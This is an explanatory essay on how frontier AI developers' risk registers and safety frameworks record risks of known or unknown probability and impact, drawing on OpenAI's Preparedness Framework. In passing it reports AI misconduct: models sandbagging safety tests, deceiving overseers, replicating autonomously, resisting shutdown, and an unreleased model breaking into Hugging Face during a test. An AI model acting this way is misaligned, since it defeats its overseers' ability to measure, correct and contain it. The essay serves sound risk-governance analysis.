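# Known and unknown probability and impact in frontier AI risk registers

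## Risk registers and AI developers' safety frameworks

A risk register is a maintained list of things that could go wrong for an organisation. Each entry describes one risk, gives its estimated probability and impact, and records an owner, a response and the next review date. Probability is how likely the event is within a stated period, and impact is the kind and size of the harm if it happens. Builders, hospitals, banks and government departments keep risk registers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also keep them in some form.

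The developers' risk registers matter to people outside the companies because some of the listed harms would fall on people who never used the product. Outsiders mostly cannot read these registers, but they can read the developers' published policies and reports, which are easy to mistake for the registers themselves.

### An ordinary entry

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a company that learns that a hacking group is likely to attack its sector. The group uses password spraying (trying common passwords against many accounts), and several of the company's critical systems still lack multi-factor authentication. In a structured poll, the security leaders put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 50 to 70%. A successful attack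 would cost between $1.7 million and $2.4 million. The figures below come from the guidance; the period, owner, response and review date are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminal group breaks into the payroll system by password spraying, causing direct and indirect financial loss |
| Probability | 60% within 12 months (range 50–70%) |
| Impact | $2.0 million (range $1.7–2.4 million) |
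| Exposure | 0.6 × $2.0 million = $1.2 million |
| Owner | Head of payroll systems |
| Response | Mitigate: add multi-factor authentication |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 |

Exposure is probability multiplied by impact, and it lets a manager rank this entry against others. A 5% chance of losing $10 million, for instance, has an exposure of $0.5 million and would rank below this entry's $1.2 million. The $1.2 million is not a predicted loss, since the company will lose either roughly $2 million or nothing.

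The example combines a probability and an impact that belong to different events, an error that anyone who keeps a register should check for. The 60% is the chance that somebody attacks, while the $2.0 million is the loss if the attack succeeds, so multiplying them treats every attack as a success. Elsewhere in the same guidance, Quinn and colleagues estimate the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds separately. In a ransomware case, they put the chance that a group targets a health database at 70% and the chance that the attack works at 30%, which gives a 21% chance of a successful attack. Multiplying that by a loss of $1.3 million to $2.5 million gives an exposure of $273,000 to $525,000.

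A single figure also hides how unsure the estimators were. Using the range of losses in the payroll calculation gives an exposure of $1.02 million to $1.44 million. Using the range of probabilities as well widens it to between $0.85 million and $1.68 million. Many registers use words instead of numbers, so that a high probability and a high impact make a high exposure. Others divide impact by type. The sample register from TxDOT, the Texas transport department, has separate columns for impact on cost, schedule and outcome, plus a status column that shows whether a risk is proposed, active or retired.

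A fuller record gives these estimates both before and after the response. If multi-factor authentication cut the chance of a successful attack to 10% and left the loss unchanged, the exposure would fall to $200,000. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and somebody with the authority has to decide whether to accept it.

### How a risk gets onto the list

Risk managers usually describe their work as a cycle. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take its stages from ISO 31000, the general international standard. In the planning stage, the organisation sets the scope of the exercise and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the sources of risk and the events that might follow from them. In the analysis stage, it estimates likelihood and consequences. In evaluation, it compares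 those estimates with the limits set during planning, and in treatment it reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

In the payroll case, the warning about the hacking group is part of identification, and the poll of security leaders is part of analysis. Management evaluates the risk by comparing $1.2 million with what the company is willing to lose, and treats it by ordering the new authentication.

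*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for public bodies, lets an organisation treat a risk without adding a safeguard, by dropping the activity, knowingly retaining the risk, or sharing it through a contract. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately leave out acceptance and transfer when they discuss frontier AI, because neither reduces the harm. Insurance, for example, can protect a developer's finances without making anyone else safer. The UK government also includes monitoring and reporting in the risk management cycle, and notes that organisations repeat the steps in practice, although they are presented in sequence.

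A risk enters the register when it is identified. Quinn and colleagues have staff describe it using four elements: the asset at stake, the threat, the weakness the threat exploits, and the impact. The columns for probability and size of loss are filled in later, during analysis, so it is normal for an entry to have blanks until then.

But the method needs a statement of harm at the start, even if only in words, which makes it harder to include risks whose consequences are obscure. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that some emerging risks may be "yet to be fully defined", but their sample record has a dollar field for impact and nowhere except the comments to mark that the size of the harm is unknown. They also warn that risks that look moderate individually can become severe in combination, as when several moderate failures cascaded into the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States.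 They advise, though this is hard to do, putting such risks in the register and managing them by the same methods as any other entry.

### What outsiders can see

The best-known public documents are safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which severe risks they assess and what they do when a model reaches a set level of danger. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies began to publish these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses the term "Tracked Categories" for the areas of capability on which it concentrates this work. Here, a tracked category is a kind of risk for which any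 developer has committed to regular tests and thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger a set response, such as stronger safeguards.

Developers also publish reports, often called system cards, alongside individual models. These include the results of tests such as red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm. For example, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers access to successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch, and described the exercise in the system card.

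Periodic risk reports are newer and more like a register. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible outside parties review them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August 2026 edition as divided by type of risk, threat model and AI model, with current capabilities, safeguards and an overall level of risk for each. Such a report can cover things that a system card would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report covers an unreleased model that had not gone through the full set of pre-deployment tests, and that Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten two of its thresholds. An earlier Anthropic risk report shows an example of the redactions, with a line in its contents list that reads "[Appendix redacted]".

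A safety framework is not a risk register, so a risk missing from a developer's framework may still be recorded inside the company. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, explains that frameworks typically cover a narrow subset of severe and irreversible risks, while many developers have broader internal policies for other risks. Anthropic makes the same point about its own policy, saying that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important and that it handles others through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

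A risk can also appear in a framework without a register entry that an outsider would recognise as complete. For example, it may be unclear who owns the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of developers, credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, but finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

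No frontier AI developer appears to have published its internal register. The closest description is in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which contains the company's answers for an OECD reporting scheme. OpenAI says it sorts risks by type, such as compliance, security, reputational or operational, and rates them by likelihood and by potential impact on users, the public and the company. It then compares each risk with set limits to classify it as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. This covers most of what a register contains, but the answer does not mention owners or review dates for individual risks. OpenAI also acknowledges that some risks, such as reputational or ethical harm, "resist easy quantification", and says it relies on expert judgement for them.

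Other evidence is indirect. In a job advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI seeks someone to maintain threat models across all areas of misuse and to help "size the remaining risk" after safeguards, so it evidently intends to keep such records up to date. Anthropic reports in its *Voluntary Commitments* that it is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certification suggests that an auditor has looked at internal processes, but outsiders cannot learn from it which risks are on the list or what estimates accompany them.

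Regulation may narrow the gap somewhat. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI compile a list of identified systemic risks. In EU law, these are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The public may still see only a summary. OpenAI, for example, describes the document it publishes for this purpose as a summary of its safety and security framework.

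### From a listed threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a developer turns a listed threat into a decision. One threat it lists is that someone with only a basic technical background uses a model to create a known biological weapon. Developers identify such specific threats through threat modelling. Analysts may start from a catastrophe and look for ways a model could help cause it, or start from a model's abilities and work out how people might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both.

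The threshold for this threat is Tier 2 of a three-tier scale. A model reaches it when it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. A developer could instead compare each model with whatever is already on the market, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a moving baseline can let risk climb gradually, which it calls "risk creep". A fixed baseline also has a drawback, since a careful developer may hold itself back while less careful rivals proceed.

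Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations for which it has set the significant score levels in advance. These evaluations measure proxies, because no one would test the risk directly by having a novice build a weapon. Some can rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has, so the company also weighs evidence from expert red teaming and outside evaluators. At times it has treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

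A model over the threshold needs safeguards, which can include monitoring its use with automated classifiers and human reviewers. OpenAI then judges the residual risk by the scale and probability of harm. If the risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These conditions serve some of the same purpose as a review date in a risk register.

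This procedure has two thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a level of capability that could enable extreme harm (Tier 2 here) from a level of risk at which the developer may still deploy the model or continue training it once safeguards are in place. An if-then rule links the two by requiring the safeguards for any model that has the capability.

OpenAI states that it estimates severity and probability for three of its four risk categories (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control), but its framework, unlike the payroll entry, does not include the estimates. The framework does say that severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Staff can use this threshold to decide which risks are severe enough to count, but it is not an estimate of impact, since an incident that kills sixty people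 and one that kills six million both exceed it.

The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has a description but no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. A framework can therefore list a risk while still lacking the measurements that should determine the response. Unlisted risks have to be found some other way. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers look for them by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts in fields that their frameworks do not cover.

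The payroll entry was easy to write because somebody could describe the event and estimate its cost. An entry can't be written the same way for a risk whose harm nobody can estimate, or for one that nobody has identified.

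## Sorting risks by known or unknown probability and impact

Project managers often sort risks in a two-by-two grid. Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, uses a typical version from David Cleden's book *Managing Project Uncertainty* (2009). One axis is what people know about an event's occurrence, and the other is what they know about its impact. Anyone who keeps a risk register can read "occurrence" as probability, since the register has a column for probability.

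A probability can be known even when the event is uncertain. In the payroll example, nobody knew whether the attack would come, but the security leaders could put the chance at 50 to 70%, which is precise enough to use.

| Probability | Impact | Illustration | Cleden's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | A delivery firm's vans break down about 30 times a year, at roughly $400 each | Known known |
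| Known | Unknown | A major storm will almost certainly reach the coast this season, but nobody can estimate the knock-on damage | Unknown known |
| Unknown | Known | A customer may invoke a new contract clause that fixes damages at $1 million | Known unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | A government may rewrite the rules of a new market, at a cost nobody can estimate | Unknown unknown |

Kim describes an "unknown known" as a risk that people know exists but whose impact they don't know. That leaves "known unknown" for the cell with unknown probability and known impact.

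These labels are a poor guide on their own because other authors attach them to different cells. In Mosaic Projects' *Types of Risk*, a guide for project managers, a "known unknown" is an event that will happen but whose timing or severity is uncertain, such as bad weather. Cleden calls this an "unknown known". Mosaic Projects uses "unknown known" for something people know without realising it, typically a mistake in the project plan. So if two managers each report five known unknowns, one may lack probabilities and the other impacts. It is safer to write "probability known, impact unknown" in the register than to use the label.

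Cleden himself has said that another weakness of the usual four-quadrant diagram is that it omits what people wrongly think they know, according to Rebel's Guide to PM's *David Cleden at the Experts' Forum*. A bad estimate goes into the known-known cell, where it looks just like a good one. The $1.2 million exposure in the payroll entry was such an estimate because it counted every attack as a success.

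### Where the terms came from

The terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" are older than the grid. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) report that engineers were already familiar with them in the 1950s. By the late 1960s both were common in American defence procurement. Lieutenant General William Bunker said in 1968 that complex weapons systems raised two kinds of technical problem, the known unknowns and the unknown unknowns. People in the industry soon shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks".

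Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the terms famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. Asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction, he replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, describing the last as "the ones we don't know we don't know". He did not mention unknown knowns, which may be why that label has never had a settled meaning.

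Rumsfeld was talking about whether people are aware that they lack some piece of knowledge. Cleden's grid uses the same words for knowledge of occurrence and impact, and this shift causes most of the problems Kim finds in the grid.

### Kim's objection to the grid

Kim argues that the axes of occurrence and impact fail to separate whether people have identified an event from whether it will happen. For example, people may be familiar with a rare event but not know whether it will happen or how bad it would be. In Cleden's grid, that event is an unknown unknown even though people have identified it.

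Kim's other example is an event with unintended consequences that nobody has identified. This problem is separate from how likely the event is or how large its expected effects are. The event could go in any of the four cells, depending on what people know about its occurrence and the effects they have already thought of, but no cell would show that a consequence was missing.

Both examples come from a flaw in the grid, which can only sort risks that someone has already identified. It leaves out any risk that nobody has imagined, even though a familiar event can end up in the unknown-unknown cell.

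Part of this objection depends on treating "uncertain" as "unknown". Suppose a river floods a town about once in a hundred years. Nobody can say whether it will flood next year, but an engineer with long river records and a survey of the buildings can estimate both the probability and the damage. If the axis stands for knowledge of probability, this rare event belongs in the known-known cell. Even on that reading, Kim's objection holds for risks that nobody has imagined.

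Kim's repair is to replace the axes with identification and certainty:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | Known known: a fact people already have | Known unknown: an event people can name, but whose occurrence or impact is uncertain |
| Not identified | Unknown known: a fact people have yet to find | Unknown unknown: an uncertain event that nobody has named |

An event counts as uncertain if either its occurrence or its impact is uncertain. Kim's example is a hurricane, whose track (including whether it makes landfall) and intensity are uncertain. Forecasters know what a hurricane is, so it is a known unknown. An unknown unknown also becomes a known unknown once someone identifies it.

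The new axes give unimagined risks a place, but they put almost every risk in the register into one cell. The payroll break-in, with its 60% chance and $2 million loss, becomes a known unknown, and so does a named catastrophe for which nobody has any figures. A register keeper therefore needs both grids, first Kim's to check whether a risk is on the list, and then Cleden's to sort the risks that are.

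### Named risks and unlisted risks

A risk register can include a named risk whose impact is unknown, so that someone can own it, choose a response and set a review date. More research may help to estimate its impact. An organisation cannot assign an owner, set a review date or commission research for a risk it has not thought of, but it can search for unidentified risks or hold a general reserve against surprises.

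People easily confuse unlisted risks with named risks whose probability and impact are both unknown when they call both "unknown unknowns". Mosaic Projects, for example, advises that only known unknowns belong in the risk register, because other kinds of risk are inherently unknown. This advice is sound for unlisted risks, but a manager who followed it while using Cleden's labels would also remove every named risk whose probability and impact are both unknown.

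The distinction also matters for an audit. If a developer's register has no named risks in the unknown-unknown cell, the staff may be leaving out risks they can't estimate, and an auditor can ask them whether they are. An auditor can't learn anything from the absence of unlisted risks, because every register lacks them. In *Management of Novel Projects Under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (2006), De Meyer, Loch and Pich warn that in research and development projects, traditional risk management can create "a false confidence that all risks have been addressed" when uncertainty is high. A neatly filled grid could create the same false confidence.

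Some cases fall between the two. Before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, people had identified the risk of a hurricane, but Kim notes that they had not identified many of its consequences. Kim distinguishes this failure to consider a whole type of harm from an estimation error, such as expecting flood damage but guessing too low. The impact of a register entry is therefore "known" only for the harms the entry lists.

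### What a probability rests on

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of when a probability is known. He distinguished three kinds of probability by how they are determined. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without rolling it. The chance that a building will burn down has to be estimated by counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has to rely on judgement, because the situation is too unlike any other for either method to work.

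Knight proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A champagne producer who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the breakages as an ordinary cost, and insurers do the same with fires by pooling many buildings. A manufacturer facing uncertainty that cannot be measured has no group of similar cases to pool.

By Knight's standard, the payroll entry is less well supported than its figures make it look, because its probability is an estimate from a poll of security leaders and not a count of attacks. Knight did not think people should ignore such estimates. He observed that business people act on them all the time, and also judge how far to trust them. A register can hold both the estimate and that judgement, with the range in one field and the grounds for the range in another.

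Some philosophers think Knight's distinction makes no practical difference. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's argument that people almost always have some subjective probability, and should use even a poorly supported one if it is the best available. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, go further. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* reports that they regard subjective probability as the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. Other probability theorists reply that there may be no firm basis for confidence in any particular value.

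Roser has a good point about decisions, since a manager who must choose today can't wait for better data. But a register also needs to show readers how far they can trust each figure. A 5% based on ten years of incident records looks the same in a spreadsheet as a 5% that somebody suggested in a meeting, and asking where the number came from, as Knight does, is a good way to tell them apart. Knight is less useful on impact, because his examples mostly concern outcomes that people can already describe, such as a burnt building.

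### When people disagree about the harm

Andy Stirling, who studies technology policy at the University of Sussex, uses a grid with almost the same axes as Cleden's. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016), he calls the four conditions risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. Under risk, people can determine both the probabilities and the outcomes. Under uncertainty, they can describe the outcomes but have no firm basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, the difficulty lies in the outcomes instead. Under ignorance, they can't fully characterise either.

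Ambiguity covers disagreements about what counts as harm and how to compare different kinds of harm, as well as missing figures. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) gives the example of genetically modified crops, where some participants in the debate worry about human health and others about rural livelihoods or who controls the intellectual property. Such disagreements can continue after the event, when everybody has seen the results.

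The main thing Stirling's grid adds for a register keeper is a distinction between impacts that nobody has measured and impacts where people dispute what to measure. A study may fill the gap in the first case. In the second, a study of one harm won't satisfy those who care about another, so the entry needs a separate line for each harm.

Stirling's "ignorance" has the same drawback as Cleden's unknown-unknown cell, since it covers both named risks without figures and risks that nobody has thought of. Most of Stirling's own examples are of the second kind. For instance, scientists had not foreseen the mechanism by which certain industrial chemicals damaged the ozone layer, so they had no risk to which they could assign even a low probability.

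Stirling presents the grid as a heuristic, not a taxonomy, because the four conditions usually occur together. Stirling also stresses that people judge a body of knowledge subjectively. A register keeper should therefore plan for two competent people sorting the same risk differently.

### Unknown to whom, and how unknown

Knight's book gives the example of an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn contains both colours, so if he has to bet, he must treat the chance of drawing a red ball as 50%. Another man knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so for him the chance is 75%. The urn is the same for both men, and the probability is unknown only to the first. Knight adds a case in between, in which somebody may look into the urn but not count the balls, and so can make only a rough estimate.

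The same happens inside organisations. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, observes that investigations of major catastrophes, such as space shuttle disasters, often find that someone on the project had key knowledge that never reached the top decision-makers. Kim makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and concludes that none was impossible to identify in advance. Kim distinguishes between knowledge about a risk that is unavailable to everyone, knowledge that is available but out of reach, and knowledge that has been found and ignored. Kim classified these disasters in hindsight, when the warnings that mattered were much easier to pick out, so the conclusion may overstate what people could have spotted at the time.

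For frontier AI, it is especially important to say who a risk's probability and impact are unknown to, because outsiders see so little. OpenAI's framework leaves out its estimates of severity and probability, so an outside reader would have to sort the risks in it as unknown, while a member of OpenAI's staff might sort some of them as known. Both could be right, so an outsider should write "no published estimate" rather than "unknown to the developer".

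Knowledge also comes in degrees, as the case of the person who looks into the urn shows. *Uncertainty in and around biophysical modelling* describes "a wide spectrum" between unknown unknowns and settled knowledge, including things that people merely suspect they don't know. A grid with two options on each axis has to divide that spectrum somewhere. Any dividing line will be partly arbitrary, but the people sorting risks can at least agree on it before they start.

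### A sorting procedure

A workable procedure has five steps. The ten-to-one limit in steps 3 and 4 is a rule of thumb, and an organisation may prefer a stricter one.

1. Write one sentence that names the event, the period and who would suffer the harm. If nobody can write that sentence, the risk is still unlisted and does not go in the grid.
2. Record whose knowledge the sorting reflects, and the date.
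3. Call the probability known if somebody can give a range for that event and period, and can support it with counts of comparable cases or with a defensible model, meaning one whose assumptions a critic could inspect and test. The top of the range should be no more than ten times the bottom.
4. Apply the same test to the impact, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. Make sure that the impact belongs to the same event as the probability. If people disagree about what counts as harm, write "unknown (disputed)".
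5. Ask a second person to sort the risk independently. If the two disagree, record both sets of reasons and use the cell that claims less knowledge until they settle it.

A range of 1% to 10% passes the test in step 3, while a range of 0.1% to 10% fails. A ranking also fails. *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research* uses the example of an uprising in a failed state, where an observer may judge that failure is more likely than success without being able to say how likely it is. Expert opinion, like the payroll poll, passes only if the experts can point to comparable cases or explain their model, however confident they are.

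The model has to rest on some understanding of how the harm comes about. *The concept of ignorance in a risk assessment and risk management context* links the definition of ignorance to scientific uncertainty. This is a helpful warning for anyone sorting risks, because an elaborate simulation of a poorly understood process can produce a narrow range that reflects only the inputs someone chose.

Step 4 also excludes a bare minimum, such as OpenAI's "more than 50 deaths", because it has no upper end.

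The tie-break in step 5 is deliberately cautious because once a figure is in the register, managers will multiply, rank and quote it, and they tend to leave out the doubts about it. As a result, some usable estimates will stay in an unknown cell for a while, but this need not delay a response. Smith and Stern (2011) point out that climate scientists' inability to determine probabilities rules out an expected-utility analysis, which weights each outcome by its probability, but does not prevent rational action. Similarly, a register entry without an exposure figure can still have a safeguard and an owner.

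### Six AI risks in the grid

Suppose the person sorting risks works for a frontier AI developer, has several years of company records, and is considering the next 12 months. The six risks below are illustrations and do not come from any developer's register.

| Event | Probability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's paid service fails for a full working day | Known: outage logs | Known: refunds set by contract |
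| Users publish a way around a new model's safeguards | Known: records of earlier releases | Unknown: depends on who uses it and for what |
| At least one in a hundred users comes to rely on a chatbot as a main companion | Known: surveys and usage data | Unknown (disputed) |
| A war stops the developer's chip deliveries for six months | Unknown: no comparable cases | Known: cost of delay to the developer |
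| A model takes lasting control of the developer's computers and staff cannot shut it down | Unknown | Unknown |
| A novice uses a model to make and release a known biological weapon | Unknown | Sorters disagree |

The published workaround is a risk that can be close to certain even though its impact is hard to estimate. If users have found a workaround after nearly every earlier release, the developer can expect another. But the developer can't tell from the release records whether it will produce a few rude jokes or give a criminal serious help.

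The difficulty with companionship is what Stirling calls ambiguity. One reviewer may count heavy reliance on a chatbot as a harm in itself, while another may count it only if users become lonelier or their health gets worse, and may see some of the reliance as a benefit. They could agree on all the usage data and still disagree about the impact.

The war has a known impact only because the entry limits the harm to the developer's own costs, which the finance team can work out from contracts and budgets. If the entry covered everyone the war would harm, the impact would be unknown as well. The wording in step 1 therefore matters, because changing a few words can move a risk to a different cell.

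Loss of control over the computers is a named risk in the unknown-unknown cell. It is a good example of Kim's rare but familiar event, because people who work on AI safety have discussed it for years. Its probability is unknown because they have no series of comparable cases to count, and its impact is unknown because the harm would depend on what the model did next. The risk can still have an entry, an owner and a review date.

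Two careful sorters could easily disagree about the biological weapon. Both would call the probability unknown, because they have no series of AI-assisted attacks to count and the developer's tests only measure proxies. One argues that the impact is known because the weapon is a known one. Past outbreaks and epidemiological models might give a range of 200 to 2,000 deaths for a particular agent and type of release. The other replies that the entry covers every known agent. Some releases would fail and kill nobody, while a contagious agent might kill millions, so the range is far too wide for the impact to count as known.

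Neither is being careless, and disagreements of this size occur even in well-studied fields. In a 2010 *Nature* article, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude, although individual reports often presented their results with little uncertainty.

Here one sorter is picturing a specific release and the other a whole category. They can make progress by splitting the entry by type of agent and sorting each part again. Some of the new entries may then have a known impact. The rest would stay in the unknown-unknown cell, where step 5 puts the original entry in the meantime.

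## Which risks developers' rules and the law put on the list

A two-by-two grid can only sort risks already on a list, so its contents depend on the rules for listing them. Developers publish some of these rules in their safety frameworks, and European and Californian law add others. Under most of the rules, whether a risk is listed depends on whether a developer can describe a route to severe harm and test a model for the abilities involved. Few require knowing how large the harm would be. As a result, the published lists contain many risks of unknown impact, and the risks they omit are mostly slow, hard to test or not yet imagined.

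Companies revise these documents often, so an auditor should record the version and date of each one and check for a newer version before relying on it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What this tends to exclude |
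|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm | Unlisted risks, and named risks with no known mechanism |
| Measurable | Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Named risks that nobody knows how to test for |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Smaller harms, and harms that nobody can place above or below that line |
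| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021 | Old harms that AI makes somewhat more common |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it | Slow harms that people could still correct |

OpenAI defines a risk as "plausible" if it is possible to identify a pathway, meaning an explanation of how the risk would happen. A risk can therefore meet this criterion without an estimate of its probability. The criterion excludes every unlisted risk, and also any named risk in the unknown-unknown cell whose mechanism is still unclear. Under such a rule, a chemical company in the 1960s could not have listed damage to the ozone layer, even if one of its chemists had vaguely worried about the upper atmosphere.

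The "measurable" criterion concerns the model's abilities. A test score gives some evidence about probability, because a model that fails every laboratory task is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but almost none about how many people the weapon would kill. The criterion therefore doesn't correspond to either axis of the grid. It can exclude a risk whose impact people understand fairly well and include one whose impact nobody can estimate.

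AI self-improvement, one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, is a risk whose impact is largely unknown. OpenAI warns that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The company can still track the risk because it can measure how much a model speeds up research. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The upper threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Neither threshold specifies a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage.

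The severity criterion concerns impact but sets only a minimum. Heavy reliance on chatbot companions would probably not meet it, because reviewers dispute what to count as harm. It would also be hard to fit under the last criterion, because any harm would build up slowly and might still be reversible.

A risk can meet OpenAI's criteria without any past cases. OpenAI accepts that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened, and it reserves the Critical level for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent". Such a threat has an unknown probability by Knight's standard. OpenAI's criteria can therefore admit many named risks from the unknown-unknown cell, provided that somebody can explain the mechanism and build a test.

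OpenAI credits Meta with some of these criteria. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 had four of the five. It had no separate criterion for measurability, but Meta required a plausible risk to come with threat scenarios that it could simulate. A risk that nobody knew how to test would therefore have been hard to add to either company's list of risks. Meta's list then covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta planned regular threat-modelling exercises with outside experts to find additions.

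### OpenAI's Research Categories

Some risks that fail the criteria go onto a second list, which OpenAI calls Research Categories. It has five entries:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, or doing worse on safety tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources;
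- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

OpenAI puts a capability here either because it needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm but weakens the safeguards against other risks.

Sandbagging affects the other risks on the list, because a model that hides an ability makes a measurable risk look smaller than it is. OpenAI plans either to find tests that overcome the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. Anyone who keeps a risk register can also assume a cautious upper bound when they suspect that an estimate is too low but can't tell by how much.

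Nuclear threats are on the second list for a different reason. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A government laboratory might therefore sort this risk into a different cell than OpenAI does.

For every Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on ways to measure the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes. OpenAI also lists a potential response for each category, which for autonomous replication is to convert it to a Tracked Category.

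This is a sensible way to record a named risk that nobody has figures for, but it falls well short of a register entry. OpenAI publishes a description and a provisional response for each Research Category, but no probability, impact, owner or next review date. A category could therefore stay on the second list for years without anyone outside the company being able to point to a missed deadline.

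Risks can also move down to this list. Long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and self-improvement used to form a single category, Model Autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI kept self-improvement as a tracked category and made the other two Research Categories, explaining that the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough. This explanation concerns how well OpenAI understood the risks, so it isn't evidence that they had become smaller.

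OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removes persuasion from the framework and leaves it to the Model Spec (the company's rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Neither list has a category for risks that nobody has named. According to AGORA's policy database entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, however, OpenAI's draft of December 2023 included a process for identifying unknown risks.

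### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin's (2026) article for The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two events prompted the decision. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI named both events in its own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

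OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November, includes a new Model Spec but no new Preparedness Framework.

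On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the old three tracked categories to assess two new models, Astra and Sol. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and Astra also met the High threshold for self-improvement. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, which may hint at how the new framework will look. Until that framework appears, auditors should use the April 2025 criteria.

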